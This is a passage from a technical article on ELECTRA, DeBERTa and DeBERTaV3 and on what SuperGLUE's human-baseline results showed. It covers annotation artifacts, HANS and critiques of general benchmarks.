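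ELECTRA's lead shrinks as the models grow, from 4.8 points for the small models to 2.9 for the base models and 1.8 for the large ones. ELECTRA-Large with 400,000 steps scored 5.0 points higher than the original BERT-Large, but the retrained BERT-Large gained 3.2 of those points while keeping the old objective. The retrained model may also be a slightly weak baseline, because a RoBERTa trained with a little less computation scored higher, at 87.9. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that their models needed more tuning or RoBERTa's training text.

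ELECTRA-Small used about a thirtieth of GPT's computation and averaged 78.0 on the test sets of eight GLUE tasks (all but WNLI), compared with GPT's 75.9. But GPT did better on MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2, the four tasks with large training sets. ELECTRA-Small's higher average came from the smaller tasks, especially CoLA, where it led by 9.2 points.

Clark and colleagues pointed out that CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, is a lot like ELECTRA's pretraining task. A badly chosen replacement word often makes a sentence unacceptable. So part of ELECTRA's lead on GLUE comes from pretraining on a task similar to one of GLUE's nine.

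For the official GLUE leaderboard, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of the longer-trained ELECTRA-Large on each task and combined the best ten. This ensemble scored 89.4 across the nine test tasks, compared with 88.1 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa had scored 88.5 when it came out, but GLUE's organisers had since banned the trick of comparing all the candidate sentences for a QNLI question. Without it, RoBERTa's QNLI accuracy fell from 98.9% to 95.4%, which lowered its overall score by 0.4 points.

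ELECTRA set a single-model record on SQuAD 2.0 with a test F1 of 91.4, ahead of ALBERT at 90.9 and RoBERTa at 89.8. Clark and colleagues suggested that learning to detect fake words might prepare a model to detect questions that only look answerable.

### Learning from all the tokens

ELECTRA differs from BERT in three ways. It learns from every token, it never receives mask tokens, and it chooses between two labels instead of predicting words. Clark and colleagues trained three models that each adopt only some of these changes, to separate their effects. All the models are the size of BERT-Base, and the scores are averages over GLUE's development sets without WNLI.

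| Model | What replaces the hidden words | What the model predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mostly mask tokens | The original word, at hidden positions | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | The generator's words | The original word, at hidden positions | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA 15% | The generator's words | Original or replaced, at hidden positions | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | The generator's words | The original word, at every position | 84.3 |
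| ELECTRA | The generator's words | Original or replaced, at every position | 85.0 |

Removing mask tokens added only 0.2 points, which may not be a real gain because each score comes from a single pretrained network. Learning from every position added 1.9 points when the model predicted words and 2.6 when it chose between two labels, so this change accounts for most of ELECTRA's 2.8-point lead over BERT.

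That could mean only that ELECTRA learns faster and BERT would catch up with enough training. The small models are evidence against this, since Clark and colleagues trained them until they had nearly stopped improving and ELECTRA was still ahead. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) tested it with far more computation, training encoders of 150 million weights on trillions of tokens until their scores stopped rising. Replaced token detection still beat masked language modelling on the average score, which left out CoLA because they considered it a confounder.

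ELECTRA's lead was largest when about 15% of the tokens were corrupted, the rate used in the original BERT and ELECTRA, and shrank as the rate moved towards 3% or 50%. Park and colleagues think a plausible wrong word gives the model more information than a blank does. This hardly matters when few tokens are corrupted, and when many are, the generator has too little context to produce plausible words. They also found that masked language models did better on GLUE and SQuAD when they hid fewer than 15% of the tokens. Some of ELECTRA's advantage may therefore come from BERT's masking rate being too high.

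### Plotting score against computation

Leaderboards rank ELECTRA-Small far below RoBERTa but don't show that training ELECTRA-Small took less than a two-thousandth of the computation. On the second page of their paper, Clark and colleagues plot the GLUE development average against the number of training operations. The graph shows which models score best for the computation they used, even if their scores aren't the highest overall, and helps readers distinguish gains due to a better method from gains due to more computation.

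The graph left out T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights that scored higher on GLUE than ELECTRA. Clark and Luong (2020) explained in a post about the release, *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA*, that T5 did not fit on the plot because it had used about ten times as much computation as RoBERTa.

Clark and colleagues hoped that others would report computation alongside scores. But an operation count for pretraining leaves out the failed experiments before it and the fine-tuning after it, including the 30 copies per task fine-tuned for ELECTRA's own leaderboard entry. The graph's vertical axis was still the GLUE average, so CoLA's resemblance to the pretraining task helped ELECTRA there as it did in the rankings.

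### DeBERTa separates words from positions

BERT adds a word's position vector to its word vector before the first layer, so the two are mixed from then on. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "decoding-enhanced BERT with disentangled attention", keeps them separate. Its motivating example is the words "deep" and "learning", which are much more closely connected when they are next to each other than when they are in different sentences. The attention score should therefore depend on both the words and the distance between them.

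Each token $i$ has a content vector, from which the network computes a query $Q^c_i$ and a key $K^c_i$ as usual. The network also has a learned vector for each distance, which gives a second set of queries $Q^r$ and keys $K^r$. The score for how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ is a sum of three dot products:

$$A_{ij}=Q^c_i\cdot K^c_j+Q^c_i\cdot K^r_{\delta(i,j)}+K^c_j\cdot Q^r_{\delta(j,i)}$$

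The first term compares the two words, as in any Transformer. The second depends on word $i$ and the distance, so "deep" can give more attention to the word right after it. The third depends on word $j$ and the distance, so "learning" can attract more attention from the word right before it. Earlier models with relative positions, including XLNet, lacked this third term. He and colleagues dropped a possible fourth term, which would compare position with position, because it adds little when positions are relative.

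The index $\delta(i,j)$ converts a distance into a row number in a table. It equals $i-j+k$, limited to the range from 0 to $2k-1$. With $k=4$, the table has eight rows. If "deep" is word 2 and "learning" is word 3, then $\delta(2,3)=3$ and $\delta(3,2)=5$, so "one to the right" and "one to the left" have different rows. All words four or more places to the right share row 0. DeBERTa used $k=512$, which gives 1,024 rows.

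The network divides the sum by $\sqrt{3d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$. If each dot product has variance $d$, as in the original Transformer's argument for scaling, the sum of three independent ones has variance $3d$. For keys of length 64, the divisor is about 13.9 instead of 8.

Suppose "deep" could draw on two copies of "learning", one right after it and one 30 words later. The content term is 10 for both because the words are identical. The two position terms are 12 and 8 for the near copy, and −3 and −1 for the far one. The scaled scores are 30/13.9 = 2.17 and 6/13.9 = 0.43, and softmax gives weights of 0.85 and 0.15, a difference due entirely to distance.

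The extra terms raise the cost of computation by about 30% over BERT or RoBERTa.

### The enhanced mask decoder

Relative distances give no direct information about where a word is in a sentence. He and colleagues give the example "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" hidden. Both blanks follow the word "new", but "store" is the subject of the sentence, and its early position is a clue to that. DeBERTa therefore also adds absolute positions, but only after all the ordinary Transformer layers, in a part called the enhanced mask decoder, just before it predicts the hidden words. He and colleagues suspected that adding absolute positions at the input, as BERT does, makes it harder for the network to learn from relative ones.

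The example is slightly weaker than it looks. "Opened" comes right after the first blank but not the second, so a network given only relative distances could tell the two apart. Pengcheng He and colleagues also wrote that their way of adding positions works much better than BERT's, but their published direct comparison shows a small difference. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, test perplexity was 19.9 with absolute positions at the end and 20.0 with them at the input.

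### DeBERTa against RoBERTa

The large DeBERTa has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, like BERT-Large and RoBERTa. It was trained on 78 gigabytes of text and two billion sequences, about half of RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes and four billion sequences. All scores in the table are for development sets. The average covers the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI, and the last row is for DeBERTaV3, the later version that uses ELECTRA's training task.

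| Model | CoLA | RTE | MNLI | SST-2 | GLUE average | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 60.6 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 93.2 | 84.05 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa | 68.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 88.82 | 89.4 | 83.2 |
| XLNet | 69.0 | 85.9 | 90.8 | 97.0 | 89.15 | 90.6 | 85.4 |
| ELECTRA | 69.1 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 96.9 | 89.46 | 90.6 | – |
| DeBERTa | 70.5 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 96.8 | 90.00 | 90.7 | 86.8 |
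| DeBERTaV3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 96.9 | 91.37 | 91.5 | 89.2 |

(DeBERTa's eight published task scores actually average 89.9.)

DeBERTa beat RoBERTa on all eight GLUE tasks, though by only 0.1 points on QQP. It trained on half as much text, but this was probably not much of a handicap, since ten times as much text had raised RoBERTa's MNLI score by only 0.3 points. DeBERTa's shorter training is more impressive than its smaller dataset. After 2.4 billion sequences, RoBERTa had scored 90.0% on MNLI and 88.7 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, and DeBERTa was 1.1 and 2.0 points ahead at a similar stage. Each of DeBERTa's training steps took about 30% more computation, which would put its total at roughly two-thirds of RoBERTa's.

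DeBERTa's headline gains over RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE need correcting. The paper's abstract reports a 2.3-point lead on SQuAD 2.0, based on a RoBERTa score of 88.4, but its own table lists RoBERTa at 89.4, which reduces the lead to 1.3 points. On RACE, DeBERTa scored 86.8% with inputs of up to 768 tokens, but 86.3% with RoBERTa's limit of 512.

For the ablations, He and colleagues trained base-sized models, including a new copy of RoBERTa, on the books and Wikipedia text used for BERT. Each score is the average development-set result from five fine-tuning runs.

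| Model | MNLI | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, retrained | 84.9 | 91.1 | 79.5 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 86.3 | 92.1 | 82.5 | 71.7 |
| Without the mask decoder | 86.1 | 91.8 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Without the content-to-position term | 85.9 | 91.6 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| Without the position-to-content term | 86.0 | 91.7 | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| Without the decoder and content-to-position | 85.8 | 91.5 | 80.3 | 68.1 |
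| Without the decoder and position-to-content | 85.8 | 91.3 | 80.2 | 68.5 |

Removing any single part of DeBERTa has little effect on its MNLI accuracy. DeBERTa's five runs ranged from 86.1% to 86.5%, so the 0.2-point drop without the mask decoder could be chance. The parts matter more for reading comprehension, where removing either position term lowers scores by more than two points on RACE and at least 1.2 on SQuAD 2.0. Even with two parts removed, DeBERTa beats RoBERTa on every test. This is most likely because it still has one relative-position term, but He and colleagues did not test a version without both terms.

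### SiFT and the 1.5-billion-weight model

He and colleagues also built a DeBERTa with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. It had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline by 29 December 2020, and Microsoft announced the result in January 2021. For this model they added a method called scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT).

SiFT builds on virtual adversarial training, which makes a tiny change to the input and penalises the network if its output changes too. Replacing a word is too large a change, so the method adjusts the word vectors instead. But their lengths vary widely, especially in very large models, so the same adjustment can affect some words far more than others. SiFT normalises the vectors before adjusting them, which makes training more stable.

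With SiFT, the big model's average on GLUE's development sets (without WNLI) rose from 91.17 to 91.93. Over two-fifths of that increase came from RTE, where the score rose by 2.6 points, or about seven questions. The large DeBERTa in the comparison with RoBERTa did not use SiFT.

### DeBERTaV3 stops a tug-of-war

*DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) kept DeBERTa's attention but replaced masked language modelling with ELECTRA's task. It also changed a part of ELECTRA that He and colleagues thought was limiting its performance.

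In ELECTRA, the generator and the discriminator use the same table $E$ of token vectors, so both losses change it. The gradient for the table is

$$g_E=\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial E}+\lambda\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial E}$$

The generator works better when "cooked" and "ate" have similar vectors, because both words fit in many of the same sentences. The discriminator has to distinguish the two words, so it works better when their vectors are far apart. If one loss pushes a number in the shared table up by 0.03 and the other pushes it down by 0.02, the number rises by only 0.01, which suits neither network. Pengcheng He and colleagues called this a "tug-of-war".

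Separate tables would end the conflict, and He and colleagues found that training converged faster with them, but the fine-tuned discriminator performed worse. Clark and colleagues had seen the same problem with ELECTRA, whose GLUE development average was 83.6 with separate tables and 84.3 with a shared one. Masked language modelling learns token vectors well because each prediction adjusts the vectors of the whole vocabulary, and the discriminator loses that benefit when it has its own table.

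DeBERTaV3 lets the discriminator use the generator's table without changing it, a method that He and colleagues called gradient-disentangled embedding sharing:

$$E_D=\mathrm{sg}(E_G)+E_\Delta$$

$E_G$ is the generator's table, and $E_\Delta$ is a table of corrections that starts at zero. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves the numbers in $E_G$ unchanged but prevents the discriminator's loss from altering them. Suppose the generator's loss raises one entry of $E_G$ from 0.50 to 0.53. The discriminator's value also becomes 0.53. If the discriminator's loss then lowers that value by 0.02, the change goes into $E_\Delta$, so the discriminator uses 0.51 while the generator keeps 0.53. After training, He and colleagues added the two tables and saved the result.

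They tested the three ways of sharing on base-sized models, with BERT's training text and the same number of steps. The scores are for the development sets.

| Token vectors | DeBERTa design, MNLI | DeBERTa design, SQuAD 2.0 F1 | ELECTRA design, MNLI | ELECTRA design, SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 88.8 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| Separate | 88.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| Shared, with stop-gradient | 89.3 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 85.9 |

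The stop-gradient adds about half a point on MNLI and 0.9 on SQuAD 2.0 with both designs, which makes the gains less likely to be due to chance. Judging roughly from the difference between the columns, DeBERTa's attention adds about one point on each task.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. To show that the two losses favor different vectors, He and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. With separate tables, it was 0.45 for the generator and 0.02 for the discriminator. But they drew the tokens at random, so most pairs had unrelated meanings. The figures show that the two tables are very different, but they don't establish that the generator had moved words like "cooked" and "ate" closer together.

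It is also unclear how much DeBERTa gained from ELECTRA's task. A DeBERTa model trained on the new task with shared vectors scored 2.5 points higher on MNLI than the original DeBERTa of the same size, and 3.8 points higher on SQuAD 2.0. But the new models also used larger batches and a higher learning rate. With those settings, He and colleagues' copy of ELECTRA-Base scored 87.9% on the MNLI development set, while Clark and colleagues had reported 85.8% on the test set. These settings may account for a good part of DeBERTa's improvement.

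DeBERTaV3-Large beat DeBERTa by 1.37 points on the GLUE development average, but it also trained on twice as much text and twice as many sequences, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens instead of about 50,000. In the earlier DeBERTa experiments, the larger vocabulary alone added about 0.4 points on MNLI. About three-quarters of DeBERTaV3's eight-task gain came from CoLA and RTE, and CoLA is the task that resembles replaced token detection.

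DeBERTaV3 also came in small sizes. The smallest scored 88.1% on MNLI, ahead of RoBERTa-Base at 87.6%. He and colleagues described it as having a quarter of RoBERTa-Base's weights, but that comparison leaves out the token vectors. The model has 128,000 tokens, each with a vector of 384 numbers, which adds 49 million weights to the other 22 million. The total of 71 million is over half of RoBERTa-Base's 125 million.

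### The tests each team chose, and a weakness they missed

The evidence for ELECTRA came almost entirely from GLUE and SQuAD. Clark and colleagues also used the average score on the GLUE development sets to choose the generator's size, decide which weights to share and compare training methods.

The DeBERTa team tested more widely. Besides GLUE, SQuAD and SuperGLUE, they used RACE, SWAG, a test of finding names in news text, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles. DeBERTaV3 added XNLI, which has entailment questions in 15 languages. A multilingual version fine-tuned only on English averaged 79.8% on XNLI, compared with 76.2% for XLM-R, an earlier multilingual model of the same type. But both DeBERTa papers relied on a few familiar tests for design decisions. The comparison of sharing methods used only MNLI and SQuAD 2.0, and the first paper called MNLI the task researchers most often used to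 track progress.

None of these tests measured how well a model can represent a whole text as a single vector, a representation search engines use to find documents that match a query. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) collected results from several groups showing that models trained on replaced token detection do badly at this. On BEIR, a collection of search tasks, DeBERTaV3-Base scored 20.2 and BERT-Base scored 38.9 after the same training for search. DeBERTaV3-Base had the higher score on GLUE's development sets, 88.1 compared with 84.7 for BERT-Base.

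Shtopko and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. The discriminator only has to decide whether each token is original, so its last layer can discard information about which word it was and which words surrounded it. They added a second task, reconstructing each word from the vectors of two nearby tokens. Giving this task more weight improved the search-type scores but lowered the GLUE scores.

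DeBERTaV3's design is still competitive for classification. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) reports that it scored higher overall than the newer ModernBERT when both were trained on the same French text.

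## January 2021: what passing SuperGLUE's human baseline showed

In January 2021, SuperGLUE's leaderboard listed two systems above the human baseline of 89.8: Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and Google's T5 + Meena at 90.2. People still did better on five of the eight tasks, and neither system would have been ahead without MultiRC, a reading task. Researchers disagreed about what such scores meant, because models had done well on other language tests by using shortcuts.

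### T5's near miss and DeBERTa's record

Google had come within a point of the human score in October 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, a Transformer with both an encoder and a decoder. T5 outputs its answer to every task as text, even when the task is to choose a label. Google trained five sizes, which scored 63.3 on SuperGLUE with 60 million weights, 76.2 with 220 million, 82.3 with 770 million, 86.4 with 3 billion and 88.9 with 11 billion. The previous record was RoBERTa's 84.6.

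Pengcheng He and colleagues report that a single DeBERTa model with only 1.5 billion weights had reached 89.9 on SuperGLUE by 29 December 2020, and that an ensemble led the leaderboard with 90.3 on 6 January 2021. Google had not yet explained how T5 + Meena improved on T5, according to VentureBeat.

Microsoft called its result "an important milestone toward general AI" but said DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding. Its researchers pointed out that people can do a new task with little or no demonstration by combining skills they already have. Microsoft had trained DeBERTa on labelled examples for each task, including about 101,000 for ReCoRD.

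Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat there was "no reason to believe that SuperGLUE will be able to detect further progress" beyond a small remaining margin.

### People still led on five of the eight tasks

The table gives test scores, averaged where a task has two metrics. The last column is the single DeBERTa model's score minus the human score.

| Task | People | DeBERTa, single | DeBERTa, ensemble | T5 + Meena | Difference |
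|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 91.3 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.05 | 96.65 | 96.7 | −1.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 | −3.2 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | 75.95 | 75.65 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.85 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 77.9 | −3.6 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| SuperGLUE score | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 | +0.1 |
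| Average without MultiRC | 93.1 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.3 | −1.2 |

The single DeBERTa model beat the human baseline by a total of 13.3 points on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, and trailed it by a total of 12.6 on the other five tasks. Dividing the difference of 0.7 by eight gives its overall lead of 0.1. WSC has only 146 test questions, so each one is worth 0.7 points on that task. DeBERTa got 140 of them right, and with 139 its overall score would have tied the human baseline.

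Without MultiRC, people lead the single model by 1.2 points and the ensemble by 0.7. But anyone who drops a task after seeing the results can choose the winner. Dropping WSC instead would raise the single model's lead over people from 0.1 points to 0.7. Wang and colleagues had weighted the tasks equally because they knew of no fair way to weight them differently.

The reasons to distrust MultiRC are stronger. In this task, a system marks each proposed answer to a question true or false. People marked every answer correctly for only 51.9% of questions, compared with 63.7% for DeBERTa. T5 had also easily beaten people on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and its developers suspected that the metrics favoured machines.

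Some of MultiRC's labels are also wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a question about what changes an object's motion, for which "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" false. *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020) lists other problems, including the question "After the Irish kings united, when did was Irish held in Dublin?" Careful readers will lose points on questions like these. A model might gain an advantage by learning some of the annotators' habits from the training set, but neither paper tested this.

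Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, proposed a different kind of average. The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ task scores and takes the $n$th root, so one very low score costs more than it does in an ordinary average:

$$\mathrm{GM}=\sqrt[n]{x_1x_2\cdots x_n}$$

Their ranking put people first with 88.7 and DeBERTa's ensemble second with 87.6. However, it included SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, which don't count towards the official score and on which people have a clear lead. With those sets included, even the ordinary average puts people ahead, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks alone, the geometric mean is 89.9 for DeBERTa and 89.1 for people. DeBERTa's lead is wider than with the ordinary average because people's MultiRC score is the lowest in the comparison.

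Models soon led even without MultiRC. By 2023, Vega v2 was the top system on the leaderboard that Declerck and colleagues reproduced. Counting one metric per task, it averaged 93.6 on the seven tasks other than MultiRC, compared with 92.9 for people. People still had the best scores on COPA, WiC and WSC.

### How researchers measured the human scores

Declerck and colleagues also examined how the human scores were produced. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions, while models had to answer all of them. The human scores on BoolQ and RTE come from majority votes, which correct many individual mistakes. The human score on WiC is the average of individual scores between 79% and 82%, so a majority vote would probably have scored higher.

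Pay also varied. Workers earned about $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD and $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's creators tested themselves. Nobody reported the pay for MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered some of the human scores. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The small samples alone make the comparison imprecise. Human accuracy of 89% on a sample of 100 BoolQ questions has a standard error of 3.1 points. This adds about 0.4 points of uncertainty to the human SuperGLUE score, roughly four times the single DeBERTa model's lead.

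Declerck and colleagues also tested six of WiC's labels by asking 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen whether a word had the same sense in two short texts. One pair was "The author gives a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "He had no clear picture of himself or his world". Eighteen people judged that "picture" had the same sense in both, but according to the official label it does not. The majority disagreed with the official label on three of the six pairs. Six pairs are too few to estimate how many of WiC's labels are doubtful, but they help explain why people score only 80%.

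Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither supported nor refuted claims of superhuman performance, because nobody had compared people and models under equal conditions.

### Guessing the label from half of the input

Beating a better human baseline would still not show that a model understood the text it was asked about, because in some datasets a model can find the right answer from clues that have nothing to do with the question.

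For the entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers relied on a few habits to write these quickly. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis replaces the details with "at least three people". The possible one adds that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The false one contains "not".

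To measure how much these habits revealed about the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and short sequences of words or letters from the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not judge entailment, but it still got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI's test questions from familiar genres. Always giving the most common label gets 34.3% and 35.4%.

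They then divided each test set into easy questions, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best entailment models of the time, scored 77.0% on MNLI overall, 87.6% on the easy questions and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models relied heavily on the workers' habits. But DIIN must also have made considerable use of the premise, because it got most of the hard questions right even though the clues in their hypotheses had led the simple classifier to the wrong label.

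The problem was common in entailment datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten of them. On six, models given only the hypothesis were more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

The evidence is mixed on whether pretrained models use clues in the hypothesis alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MNLI's development set and tested BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the hypotheses. All three scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, about the same as always giving the most common label, and the paper took this as a sign that the models did not use such clues. That doesn't follow, because a model that normally receives two sentences may give the same label every time when one is missing, even if it uses the clues when it has both.

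Nie and colleagues ran a better test by training RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from the training set of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool models. It got 51.9% right on MNLI, so RoBERTa could use clues in the hypotheses. With the premises as well, it got 86.3%. On the second round of Adversarial NLI, the premises added almost nothing (43.3% with them and 42.6% without).

### HANS: pairs in which the same words mislead

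McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that involves both sentences. A model might answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They tested three versions of this rule, each narrower than the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** The hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
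- **Subsequence:** The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The rule fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" if the hypothesis is "The lawyer danced" and the premise is about the senator.
- **Constituent:** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

In MNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so training on it does little to keep a model from learning the rule.

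McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around these rules. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all.

They then fine-tuned BERT-Base on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it was almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but scored far below the chance level of 50% when the answer was "not entailment". It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, and 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

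HANS is hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both answers (75% and 77%), so they were probably not following the same rules as BERT.

The experiment is strong evidence that the fine-tuned BERT ignored word order in sentences like these, but much weaker evidence about how it got 84% on MNLI. The hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise in only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, or 0.6%. The strict rule therefore applies to very few of the questions, although BERT may also have used a looser version.

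McCoy and colleagues traced the failure mainly to the training data. When they added 30,000 examples of the same kinds as those in HANS, equal to about 8% of MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. When they left some kinds of sentence out, BERT handled some of the missing kinds well and failed on others. When the added examples included passive sentences that do not entail their hypothesis but none that do, BERT got 0% of the missing kind right.

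### A near-human score on arguments falls to chance

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, investigated a BERT score that seemed too good. Each question in the dataset gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the system has to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

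BERT-Large's best of 20 runs got 77.0% right, less than three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a useful clue. In 64% of the questions, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. In the test set, the assumption with "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other clues too.

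Niven and Kao next trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still got 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best result by about four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added these gains together and concluded that clues accounted for the entire 77%. That calculation is shaky because it compares the luckiest run of each version. The median run got worse when they added the reason or the claim.

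Their other experiment is more convincing. They added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, for example to "Google is a harmful monopoly", so that the other assumption became the right answer. Every word in the assumptions then occurred equally often in right and wrong answers, so individual words no longer helped. A system that followed the arguments should have done about as well as before. BERT's best run fell to 53.3%, and its median was 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

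HANS and this argument task are not part of SuperGLUE, but Declerck and colleagues found similar patterns in CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks. CB asks whether a text entails a clause taken from it. The answer is usually yes if the clause appears unchanged, and no if it follows a phrase such as "I don't think". Declerck and colleagues did not measure how much models gained from these patterns.

### Bowman's warning about outdated failures

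Bowman had helped expose the crowdworkers' habits in SNLI and MNLI. But in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he warned that researchers who wanted to counter hype were understating what current models could do by citing older models' failures as if they still applied.

HANS results are easy to misuse in this way because McCoy and colleagues tested a 2018 model with 110 million weights. SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set, in which many sentence pairs also share nearly all their words, but reduced the three labels to two. Scores on this set give an idea of how quickly models improved. BERT-Large scored 23.0 in 2019, and DeBERTa's ensemble scored 66.7 in 2021. By 2023, the leaderboard listed 72.9 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, compared with about 77 for people.

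A low score can also come from how researchers run a test. Declerck and colleagues cite a COPA score of 58.0 for ChatGPT with no examples in its prompt, where guessing gets 50. The older GPT-3 had scored 92.0 with 32 examples. ChatGPT's low score therefore probably reflects the prompt or the scoring more than an inability to recognise likely causes.

Models of 2025 and 2026 handle far harder reasoning than HANS requires, so BERT's mistakes on it don't show what they can do. But flaws in the test data still matter, because if a model can answer a question without the premise, a right answer is poor evidence that it can judge entailment, however capable it is. HellaSwag has the same problem, since newer models can answer many of its questions without the context.

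### Raji's objection to general benchmarks

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised an objection that cleaner data would not solve. They were concerned with construct validity, or how well a test measures what people claim it measures. They accepted that SuperGLUE can show how well a system handles the benchmark's eight tasks, but not that it measures general language understanding.

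Raji and colleagues took their paper's title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. One room is for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They thought that general benchmarks were just as arbitrary. They argued that a test of general understanding would have tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of what understanding involves. SuperGLUE's creators instead chose tasks from other researchers' proposals, partly for practical reasons such as licences.

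The resulting tasks are all in English and use only text. They also require both knowledge of English and knowledge of the world. One COPA question asks why a child became immune to a disease, and the answer is that he received the vaccine. Someone who knew English perfectly could still get this wrong if they had never heard of vaccines. Knowledge of the world has no natural limit, so no list of questions can cover all of it.

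Raji and colleagues also objected to averaging scores across tasks, which treats a point on each task as equally important. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

SuperGLUE's creators had claimed less than the publicity suggested. They described the benchmark as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language technology and warned that a good score on its gender-bias test does not prove that a model is unbiased. Microsoft also qualified its claim, but Raji and colleagues quoted only its sentence about a milestone. The name General Language Understanding Evaluation and the human score on the leaderboard nevertheless encouraged people to draw the stronger conclusion.

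A finite test can measure something much larger if, like an opinion poll, it samples from a known population. SQuAD comes close to this, since its articles are a random sample of prominent Wikipedia pages, and its scores give some indication of how well a model would answer questions on similar pages. Nobody has a list of everything that language understanding involves, so SuperGLUE's tasks could not be a random sample of it.

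Raji and colleagues recommended benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks. To study broader abilities, they suggested other methods, such as analysing a system's errors and building sets of questions that each test a particular skill. Their objection applies equally to the general benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. A fixed set of tasks can overstate a model's general ability or miss things the model does well.

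## BERT-style models from 2021 to 2026

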